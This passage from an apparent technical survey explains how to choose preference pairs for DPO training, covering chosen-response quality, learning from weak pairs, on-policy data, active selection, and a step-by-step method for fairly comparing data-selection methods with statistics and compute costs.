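Using the response at $\mu-2s$ as the rejected one, instead of the worst response, improved every model by 0.7 to 5.0 points. Xiao and colleagues call this position crucial, but the table supports a less strict rule, since a rejected response of average quality did almost as well for the instruction-tuned Llama model. The largest losses came when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one.

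The researchers tracked training loss for six datasets. It was lowest for the one that paired the best responses with the worst, so they suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may often be obviously broken, and the model can then learn to avoid it without learning much about quality.

The recommended rule uses the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. The worst of five is meant to approximate $\mu-2s$. If rewards follow a normal distribution, it is closer to $\mu-s$, because the lowest of five draws is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the lowest of 200. The rule can still work because rejected responses at $\mu-s$ and $\mu-2s$ gave fairly similar results.

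With this rule, win rates generally rose as $n$ grew, though the instruction-tuned Llama model's dipped slightly between 100 and 200 samples. With 400 samples, that model had a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best against worst. But the SimPO paper had already reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with five samples. Generating 80 times as many responses therefore gained about one point in length-controlled win rate and 2.7 points in raw win rate. The finding is more useful as a warning to people who already have many samples than as a reason to generate hundreds.

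### A current set of rules

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, add filters to the usual procedure. For each prompt, they sample four responses from the SFT version of the model in training. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, grades each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They pair the best response with the worst and keep the pair only if it meets three conditions:

- The higher score is above 6.
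- The scores differ by at least 2.
- The longer final answer has at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one.

For example, a prompt whose responses score 9, 8, 8 and 6 passes the first two tests. A prompt whose responses score 6, 4, 3 and 2 fails because even the best response is mediocre, and one with scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 fails because the responses are too close. Safety prompts have a separate scale from 1 to 5. The higher score must be above 3 and exceed the lower score by at least 1.

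The score conditions favor prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. This may be why one source of English mathematics problems supplied 5,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model at low reasoning effort and another 5,000 at medium effort, but only 874 at high effort. Longer reasoning may have made the four answers more alike in quality, although a limit on total length may also have removed some pairs. The evaluation covers only the finished models, so it doesn't show how much any of the three conditions helped.

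### Whether the chosen response or the difference matters more

Requiring a high top score protects the quality of the chosen response, while requiring a score difference protects the contrast. Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen response matters much more. Their argument starts from the model that DPO would produce with unlimited data and training. Write $\pi_w(y)$ for the probability that a response $y$ to a given prompt appears as the chosen one, and $\pi_l(y)$ for the probability that it appears as the rejected one. Then

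$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To see why, take two responses $a$ and $b$, and assume that the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other. The data then contain "$a$ over $b$" and "$b$ over $a$" in the ratio $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit margin equals the logarithm of that ratio:

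$$\beta\,\big[g(a)-g(b)\big]=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Each response therefore gains $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ in log-probability, up to a constant, which gives the formula. Unlike the original derivation of DPO, this one does not need the Bradley–Terry model.

If $\beta=1$ and the reference model writes the rejected responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. They also prove that if the chosen responses stay fixed while the current model keeps writing new rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses. The rejected responses then contribute little, because the gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. On UltraFeedback,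 this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT.

In their main experiment, they ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model and varied one side of the pair at a time. They trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 on prompts from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, a smaller set of conversations. The table gives length-controlled win rates, in per cent, averaged over three runs. The model's win rate before DPO was 12.7%.

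| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response made a difference of at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one made a difference of up to 10.7. A better chosen response also widens the reward gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Raising the average reward of the chosen responses by 2.2 points, with the gap held at about 3.5, added 8.7 points to the win rate. When the chosen responses were kept the same, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added only 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

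### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue instead that two weak responses can improve a stronger model if one is better than the other. They first tested this with bold section headings, which are easy to count. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training the model with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

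They then applied the idea to ordinary training, using the same Tulu 3 starting model as Pan and colleagues. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote all the chosen responses and one with 1.5 billion wrote all the rejected ones, so nobody had to judge individual pairs. GPT-4o's later judgments matched about 80% of these assumed preferences.

| Training pairs | Average over 11 benchmarks (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
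|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The original pairs contain responses from much larger models, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Pairs from the small Qwen models worked just as well. Even pairs from the two smallest models helped, although the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses averaged only 45.8% on the same benchmarks.

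Pan and colleagues' formula allows for this. Suppose 60% of the reference model's answers are correct, compared with 40% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. Correct answers are twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and wrong answers are 0.75 times as common. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives correct answers a weight of $0.6\times2=1.2$ and wrong ones $0.4\times0.75=0.3$, so the trained model is right $1.2/1.5=80\%$ of the time. SFT on the chosen responses would pull the model's accuracy toward 40%. The chosen responses therefore strictly limit the trained model only in special cases, such as when $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model.

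The two papers' experiments also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both groups found that some contrast is necessary but that adding more soon stops helping. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade samples from each model on a five-point scale. Performance rose as the average difference in grade increased to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

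Both also found that poor chosen responses limit the gain. Geng and colleagues saw little further benefit once the chosen responses were about as good as the starting model's own. Many of the "low" and "medium" responses in the other experiment may have been below that level, which would explain why improving them helped so much. Researchers could check this by scoring the starting model's own answers with the same reward model.

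The choice of benchmark explains another part of the disagreement. In the UltraFeedback experiment, improving the chosen responses had a large effect on AlpacaEval scores but changed GSM8K scores by only about two points. A gain of 10 points on AlpacaEval alone would raise an average over 11 benchmarks by less than one point. This cannot be the whole explanation, because training on the pairs from small Qwen models also produced good results on AlpacaEval.

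Training on better responses can even harm a model. The Tulu model got worse after training on pairs with one response from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. The log-probabilities of both responses fell, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because it makes the model less likely to give good answers.

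They also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarity between the student's weights and the correct ones, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the same for the two teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. The useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

It is positive whenever the first teacher is better, even if the student is better than both. The teachers' errors add noise, but in high dimensions it is mostly unrelated to the student's own errors. But the signal shrinks as the student improves. For the same two teachers, it is more than six times as strong at $\alpha_0=0.6$ as at 0.95. If language models behave similarly, weak pairs will help strong models less. The experiments only go up to 8 billion parameters.

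### When a model's own responses help

Many developers prefer on-policy responses because the model then learns from its own mistakes. The formula for the DPO optimum supports this, since lowering the probability of a response has little effect if the reference model would almost never write it. But the pairs from small Qwen models were entirely off-policy and worked well, so on-policy responses aren't essential.

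Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two kinds by training each model either on UltraFeedback's responses or on its own responses to the same prompts. The same preference model labelled both sets. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are length-controlled win rates, and the last shows how often the preference model favored each model's own responses over UltraFeedback's.

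| Starting model | Before (%) | After UltraFeedback's responses (%) | After own responses (%) | Own responses preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62 |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40 |
| Zephyr 7B, after one round on UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35 |
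| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22 |

On-policy responses helped more when the model already wrote better answers than those in the dataset. They could lower the win rate of weaker models. Zephyr began to benefit more from on-policy responses after one round of training, so a developer could reasonably start with existing responses and switch to on-policy ones later.

Developers can also run the comparison in the last column as a test before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares two responses from the model being trained with two from the dataset, and developers then train on the source that wins more often. The test picked the better source in nearly every case, but it failed for a Zephyr model that had already trained on its own responses. The preference model favored that model's new responses 58% of the time, but training on UltraFeedback's responses still gave the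 larger gain.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer and later needs good ones to refine its answers. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. The Llama 3 responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's, and by 8.6 points in the second, compared with 3.0.

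The first-round result is hard to reconcile with the view that only the quality of the chosen response matters. One possible explanation is a lack of variety. Another is that both of Llama's responses were far better than Zephyr's own, as with the pairs from the large Qwen models that harmed Tulu.

A small share of on-policy data may be enough. When Pan and colleagues mixed 10% on-policy data into pairs with good chosen responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With poor chosen responses, adding 10% raised the win rate by only about two points.

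Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that, during on-policy training, a scorer retrained only on fresh samples can get worse, because the improved model no longer makes the mistakes that the scorer has to recognise.

### Choosing which pairs to label

The active learning method of Muldrew and colleagues chooses pairs for labelling in two steps. It first looks for prompts on which the model is unsure what to write. With $M$ sampled responses $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(M)}$ to a prompt $x$, it estimates the entropy as

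$$H(x)\approx-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta\big(y^{(i)}\mid x\big)$$

and keeps the prompts with the highest values. Among their responses, it then selects the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins, so it ends up with pairs that the model ranks confidently.

The second step seems odd, because a model may have little left to learn from pairs it is already confident about. If a pair has a margin of 3 and the model's confidence is justified, the label will agree with the model 95% of the time. The pair's expected weight in the DPO gradient is then about 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no margin. Choosing pairs with large margins does avoid nearly identical responses, and it can expose confident mistakes. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such mistakes are common early in training, which would make the rule more useful then than later.

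Their own method, ActiveDPO, chooses pairs that would move the model in directions the labelled data have not yet covered. Write $\delta=G_1-G_2$ for the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. This is the direction in which DPO would train, except that its sign depends on the missing label. Up to a constant factor, the uncertainty of a pair is

$$u=\sqrt{\delta^\top V^{-1}\delta},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{j}\delta_j\delta_j^\top$$

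where the sum runs over the pairs already selected and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Reversing the sign of $\delta$ leaves $u$ unchanged, so the method doesn't need to know which response is better.

The soup and discount pairs from the discussion of fine-tuning methods show how this works. Their differences were (2, 0) and (0, 1). With $\lambda=1$ and no labels yet, their uncertainties are 2 and 1, so ActiveDPO selects the soup pair first. Another pair with the same difference would then have an uncertainty of only 0.89, while the discount pair's is still 1, so the discount pair comes next. The method favours pairs that differ from those already selected, but it doesn't take into account that the developer wanted better arithmetic, not friendlier closing lines.

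Lin and colleagues derive $u$ from a bound on the error in the estimated difference between two rewards. They prove the bound for very wide, fully connected networks and acknowledge that they don't have a full proof for transformers, the architecture of language models. As in LESS, they compress the gradients to save memory and scale them so that response length doesn't dominate the choice.

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on Reddit summaries and long-form questions with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and each method chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. A reward model labelled the pairs and scored the trained models' answers to 100 prompts. Models trained on ActiveDPO's choices generally scored highest. On summaries with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, however, ActiveDPO did about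 as well as the other methods, and Lin and colleagues note that such methods tend to differ less on larger models. The entropy-and-margin method did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama.

#### Random selection as a rival

In April 2026, Oh and colleagues published a broader test of the entropy-and-margin method. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on on-policy responses to improve harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5. In each experiment, the same judge labelled the training pairs and compared the trained model's answers with those of its SFT version. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and also measured average accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

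Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all six with judges from the GPT-5 family. The table shows some of the more informative results. Its last two columns give the change in general accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model, task and judge | Win rate: random (%) | Win rate: active (%) | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
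| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback, Skywork | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The clearest benefit of active selection was that Gemma collapsed less often in harmlessness training. In one collapse with Beaver, a reward model for safety, Gemma's answers shrank from about 200 characters until all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500. The judge still preferred the empty responses to the original model's answers more than 70% of the time.

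This protection is less reliable than the first two rows suggest. An average loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 is about what one failed run and two normal ones would produce. Active selection didn't prevent the collapses on UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, and the Llama model that collapsed with DeBERTa was the one trained on actively selected pairs. A better judge seems a safer remedy, since neither method caused a collapse with any of the GPT-5 judges.

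Active selection also took 20.2 times as long per cycle of selection and training, at 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra GPU time is hard to justify when a reward model can label pairs at almost no cost. It could be worthwhile when experts have to read long answers, but only if the selected pairs improve the model more than random ones, and in most of these experiments they did not. Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection works well because a capable model's own responses are already informative.

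The study covers only one active method and two datasets, and all its models are fairly small. ActiveDPO's results show that a different method can beat random selection, at least when each round adds only 50 labels. Oh and colleagues used roughly 10,000 labels in total, and careful selection probably matters less with that many. But the entropy-and-margin method was unreliable in both papers, and ActiveDPO's advantage was measured with the same reward model that labelled its training data. Testing ActiveDPO with GPT-5 as the judge, and also measuring general accuracy, would show whether the advantage is real.

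## Comparing selection methods fairly

A model trained on selected pairs can beat one trained on all the data even if the selection is no better than random. Training on a subset usually takes fewer steps, and with DPO that alone can produce a better model. Many published comparisons also put rival methods at a disadvantage, for instance by running them at an unsuitable selection ratio. A fair test rules out both explanations for a method's apparent advantage.

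### Step 1: Include random subsets and the starting model

Random subsets sometimes beat the full data too. When Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 random pairs from TL;DR, it won 46.5% of its comparisons, but only 36.75% when trained on all 92,858 pairs. On HH-RLHF, the model did better with the full data, winning 92.0% of comparisons rather than 84.25%. Both tests used 400 prompts, and both gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

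Qi and colleagues got a similar result on Skywork, where a random tenth gave a length-controlled win rate of 19.60% and the full data 18.13%. They report that their own method beat the full data in 88% of cases, which is seven of the eight win rates in their table. By the same count, random selection beat the full data in four of the eight. (They also give a figure of 67.5% for reward models, but their table shows 11 wins out of 20, or 55%.)

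On average, a random subset has the same share of good pairs and wrong labels as the full dataset. If training on it gives a better model, better data cannot be the reason. A selection method therefore has to beat random subsets of the same size before we can credit its scores for an improvement.

A fair comparison needs several random subsets as baselines, because some happen to produce better models than others. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used five to test methods for selecting SFT data. Each method selected 10,000 examples from a large instruction dataset to train Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most methods scored within the range of the five random runs, a few scored below the worst of them, and none had a statistically significant advantage. A test with five random runs can miss a small benefit, so these results don't prove that the methods are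 useless.

Random selection is easier to beat when the goal is narrow. In *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on random subsets of one instruction pool averaged 51.4% over three seeds on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. Random selection again beat training on the full pool, which gave 47.5%. But LESS, which selected examples for that test, reached 62.6%, and its lead over random selection was far larger than the variation between seeds.

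A fair comparison also needs the starting model's score. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that studies of selecting fine-tuning data often leave it out. *Less Data, Better Alignment* includes it. Training on the selected examples gave an MT-Bench score of 7.50, compared with 7.10 for a random subset of the same size and 7.08 for ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs. The Mistral model had scored 7.41 before this training, so most of the gain over ordinary DPO comes from avoiding the drop in score that ordinary DPO caused.

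### Step 2: Match training steps as well as pairs

Researchers usually train every model for the same number of epochs, so a smaller dataset means fewer updates. Deng and colleagues used two epochs throughout. At a fixed batch size, their run on the full TL;DR dataset made about 46 times as many updates as the run on 2,000 pairs.

Kim and colleagues trained for three epochs in batches of 128, which is about 1,030 updates on all the helpfulness pairs and 51 on a twentieth of them. Their Llama model lost 5.4 points of general ability with all the pairs and 2.1 with a random twentieth. The random pairs were no safer than the rest, so the longer training probably caused the extra loss.

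More updates can also make a model's answers worse. The DPO loss keeps falling as margins widen, even after the model has learned the useful part of the preferences, and the model drifts further from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents this over-optimisation for DPO and two related methods in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

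Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest doesn't solve the problem, because it can miss the best checkpoint. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) shows training curves in which checkpoints with a higher held-out loss had better win rates. The paper rules out early stopping altogether because win rates are not available during training. Researchers can still save checkpoints and use a reward model to compare their answers afterwards, as Gao and colleagues did to track their runs.

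To separate the effect of the data from the effect of training time, researchers can vary both. Suppose a dataset has 60,000 pairs, a method selects 6,000 of them, and each update uses 120 pairs. Two epochs take 100 updates on the subset and 1,000 on the full data. A complete design trains on each set for both lengths of time:

| Training pairs | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Selected 6,000 | Each pair twice | Each pair 20 times |
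| Random 6,000 | Each pair twice | Each pair 20 times |
| All 60,000 | A fifth of the pairs, once each | Each pair twice |

Comparing the selected and random sets within a column shows what selection adds. Comparing the random set with all the pairs in the same column shows whether having a larger number of distinct pairs helps. Most papers compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which mixes these effects with the length of training. Each run should also complete its own learning-rate schedule, because a run that stops a tenth of the way through a long schedule never reaches the low learning rates at the end.

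*Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) gives an example of such matching from outside language models. One baseline discards examples during training, so the researchers enlarged its batches to keep the number of examples in each update the same. Even then, the baseline trained on estimated labels and could reuse discarded examples, while the new method used true labels and a fixed subset. The researchers acknowledge that their results reflect all of these differences together.

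Researchers could also train with each method on the same total number of pairs, counting repeats. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) does this for fine-tuning, with a pool of 10,000 examples and budgets of 10,000 to 50,000 example uses. Testing several budgets is more informative than testing one, because a small, excellent set may win when training is short but become repetitive when it is long.

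### Step 3: Run rival methods as their authors intended

Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' method, keeps about half of UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues tested it with 10% of the pairs and Kim and colleagues with 5%, because each study kept the same share for every method. This may be unfair to Selective DPO, because Gao and colleagues had already found that it performs worse when it keeps too few pairs, leaving only the simplest examples.

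In the chat tests by Qi and colleagues, Selective DPO did no better than random selection on SHP and 0.5 to 2.1 points worse on the other three datasets. The ratio may not be the only reason. Qi and colleagues describe the method as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low uncertainty from a reward model, but Gao and colleagues choose pairs by validation loss and use no reward model. If Qi and colleagues followed their description, they tested a different method. Kim and colleagues describe the method correctly, and in their experiments it beat random selection on preference accuracy even at 5%.

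Running each method with the fraction of preference pairs used in its original paper shows how well it works as recommended. Running every method with the same fraction shows which one ranks pairs better at that size. A paper should report both results, and ideally a curve of performance over fractions such as 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

Differences between selection methods should shrink as the share of data selected grows, because the subsets overlap more. A selected half of a dataset has about 50% of its pairs in common with a random half, compared with about 10% for a selected tenth and a random tenth. Nayak and colleagues found this pattern in fine-tuning, where the best methods had a clear advantage at small budgets that faded at larger ones. *Chasing Random* (2024) also found that methods that beat random selection in one setting could do worse than it when the dataset, budget or benchmark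 changed.

Before comparing a rival method with others, researchers should reproduce one of its published scores using its original code and settings. This would catch broken runs, and Pang and colleagues' rerun of Selective DPO on the instruction-tuned Llama model may have been one.

### Step 4: Give every arm the same tuning

Djuhera and colleagues held all training settings constant when they compared preference datasets, because earlier studies had used different models and settings, which made their results hard to compare. Constant settings remove that problem, but they can favor whichever dataset they happen to suit. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tested a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes from one family. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one training dataset did not transfer to another.

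The same is probably true of a dataset and its subsets. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate of ordinary DPO separately for UltraFeedback and for Argilla-7k, which is about a ninth of the size. The best rate they found was 4 to 30 times higher on the smaller dataset, depending on the model. They searched different ranges for the two datasets, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but a higher rate makes sense because a run with fewer updates needs larger steps to move the model as far. If a selected tenth and the full data both use the full data's learning rate, the subset run may train too little, and if both use a rate tuned for the subset, the full-data run may move the model too far.

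Researchers should tune the learning rate and $\beta$ for every method they compare, including random selection and training on the full data, with the same number of trials for each. In their main Llama comparison, Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for Selective DPO and three for WPO, another method, which modifies the DPO loss. They took the score for ordinary DPO from another paper.

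Trying more settings raises a method's best measured win rate even when the settings make no difference. Suppose five settings are equally good, and chance moves each measured win rate by about 1.4 points. The best of the five will then look about 1.6 points better than it is, and the best of three about 1.2 points better. A baseline run only once gets no such advantage. The effect is smaller when all settings are tested on the same prompts, because they then share part of the error.

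To remove this advantage, researchers can choose settings on one set of prompts, then retrain with new seeds for the final test. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* found that checkpoints from partway through training give useful early signals, so researchers can stop some trials early.

Showing results across a range of $\beta$ values can be more informative than picking one. Kim and colleagues trained at five values from 0.01 to 0.5 and plotted general ability against preference accuracy. A method that does better along the whole curve is more convincing than one that does better at a single $\beta$, where the difference may arise only because the other method moved the model further from the reference model.

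### Step 5: Keep the judge and the test prompts out of selection

Gao and colleagues chose the 50% ratio for UltraFeedback through experiments on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, then used the same prompts for their main results. They scored responses with a reward model called ArmoRM when choosing the ratio and with GPT-4 Turbo for the main results. They also suggest that others tune the ratio on AlpacaEval 2.

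The resulting bias is probably small, because they chose only one number and the gains in raw win rate were large. It would matter more for a lead of one or two points, or for a method with several adjustable weights. Researchers can easily avoid it by using held-out UltraFeedback prompts to choose the ratio, the settings and the checkpoint, and looking at the AlpacaEval results only once.

The model that scores pairs for selection should not also judge the final answers. Selecting pairs by one reward model's scores trains the target model on that reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. *Less Data, Better Alignment* shows how misleading such a judge can be. It used Qwen models to select examples and included a test based on Qwen's labels, which it presents only as a diagnostic. On that test, KTO scored 78.3% when trained on the random subset and 36.4% when trained on 20,000 ordinary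 examples. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4o graded, the random subset did worse, scoring 7.10 against 7.25 for the ordinary examples.

The main evidence came from GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which had helped select the data. The evaluation also included 200 prompts from real conversations that had not been used for generation, filtering or tuning.

Fully separating the judge from the source of the preference labels is harder on UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 supplied the original grades and models from the same family often judge the results. Every arm of the comparison benefits from this overlap to some extent. A method that keeps the pairs where GPT-4 most clearly preferred one response may benefit more, so at least one judge should come from another family.

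### Step 6: Compare the lead with the noise

With a win rate of $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{805}}\approx0.014$$

for a win rate of 20% on AlpacaEval 2, or about 1.4 points. If two runs had independent errors of this size, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt2$ times as large, or 2.0 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the runs would have to differ by nearly 4 points before we could rule out chance. (Length-controlled win rates come from a fitted statistical model, so for them this is only an approximation.)

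The method of Qi and colleagues scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than random selection on the four datasets, well short of a 4-point lead. If the method had no effect and the tests were independent, it would come out ahead on all four one time in 16. But the tests used the same prompts, so the evidence is weaker than that.

BeeS leads random selection by about 5 to 10 points, and all four of these leads exceed the threshold for their win rates, but none of its leads over the full data does. Deng and colleagues' evidence that BeeS picks better pairs than random selection is therefore stronger than their evidence that a tenth of the data beats all of it.

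#### Paired prompts

Treating the runs as independent wastes information, because both models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are easy to win and others nearly impossible, and this affects both models alike. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Random-subset model wins | Random-subset model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Selected-subset model wins | 12% | 9% |
| Selected-subset model loses | 8% | 71% |

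The win rates are 21% and 20%. Only the 17% of prompts on which the models had different results affect the comparison. With $b=0.09$ and $c=0.08$ for the two kinds of disagreement, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx0.0145$$

or 1.45 points instead of 2.0. The lead of one point now has an interval from about −1.8 to 3.8. That is narrower than before but still includes zero. With this level of agreement, it would take about 6,500 prompts for the interval around a one-point lead to exclude zero, compared with 12,500 without pairing.

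A judge can also compare the two models' answers directly, instead of comparing each with the same strong opponent. When both models usually lose to that opponent, most prompts provide little evidence of which model is better. *Less Data, Better Alignment* uses direct comparisons on 129 held-out prompts. GPT-4o preferred the new model to one trained with SimPO on 50.4% of them and the SimPO model on 27.1%. The net lead of 23.3 points has an interval of roughly 9 to 38 points, so even this small test can detect a difference that large.

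#### Several seeds

More prompts can't show how much the result would change if someone trained the models again. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation between training runs and $s$ the number of runs per method. The total standard error is then approximately

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2+\frac{2\tau^2}{s}}$$

If $\tau$ is one point, a single run of each method gives an interval of about ±4.8 points without pairing and ±4.0 with it. Four runs of each narrow the paired interval to ±3.2. Averaging the four runs also reduces the noise in each prompt's result, which narrows the interval a little more. Beyond four runs, the interval's width is limited mainly by the number of prompts.

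Each repetition should redo every step that involves chance. For random selection, that means drawing a new subset, not just reshuffling the old one. For BeeS, it means choosing a new set of 2,000 pairs to prepare the scorer, and for Selective DPO, making new splits of the data. Otherwise the interval leaves out the variation that comes from selection.

Rare failures, such as the collapses Oh and colleagues saw, require even more seeds. It is also better to report every run and state the number of collapses separately than to average over them.

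### Step 7: Look beyond one win rate

A selection rule may work mainly because it tends to select pairs with long responses. Training on the longest pairs, as Qi and colleagues did, shows whether such pairs are useful on their own, but not whether selecting by margin helps among pairs of similar length.

A length-matched random subset can test whether a selection method's gain comes from response length. To build one, researchers group all the pairs by the length of the chosen response and by the difference in length between the two responses. From each group, they randomly draw as many pairs as the method took from it. If the method beats ordinary random selection but not this subset, length explains the gain. When a pool combines several datasets, researchers can match each dataset's share in the same way.

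Tests of general ability belong in the main results. BALIGN measures capability loss alongside preference accuracy, and one often changes without the other. With Selective DPO, the Mistral model averaged 58.4% over six general benchmarks at a ratio of 50% and 62.1% at 60%, compared with 60.5% for ordinary DPO. Someone who set the ratio by chat results alone could easily miss this difference.

The results should also hold for more than one judge and more than one target model. Two judges from different families are a reasonable minimum. The target models should differ in family and size, because the best share of difficult pairs may depend on model size.

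A method's performance can also depend on the size of the pool. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested several methods by using each to select 10,000 fine-tuning examples from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. Several, including IFD and random selection, did worse with the larger pool. Most methods for selecting preference data have only been tested on pools of 60,000 to 400,000 pairs, and their ranking could change on a larger, messier pool.

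A test of this kind would take about three days on four GPUs at the speed of Deng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter runs. The test could compare four arms, each with a tenth of the usual training on UltraFeedback: the selected pairs, random pairs, length-matched random pairs, and the full data stopped after the same number of updates. Two target models and four seeds would make 32 runs, and trying six settings for each arm and model would add 48, for a total of 80.

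### Step 8: Count the cost of selection

Papers often report the share of data they used as if it were the share of compute. Selective DPO's final run uses half the pairs, but the method also trains six scorers on half the data each, so training takes about as much compute as 3.5 runs on the full data. Scoring each pair then takes eight forward passes, because three scorers and the reference model each process two responses. This is about as much compute as another epoch of DPO, which brings the total close to 4.5 full runs.

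The ranking can be reused, for instance to tune settings or train other models. Each later run takes half as much compute as a full run, so the method begins to save compute after eight runs.

For an 8-billion-parameter target model, selecting data from UltraFeedback with BeeS and training on it takes about as much compute as 0.7 epochs on the full dataset, compared with two epochs for training on everything. Scoring the data with BeeS's 3-billion-parameter model and 8-billion-parameter reward model takes a little less than half the compute of a full epoch, and training for two epochs on the selected tenth adds another 0.2.

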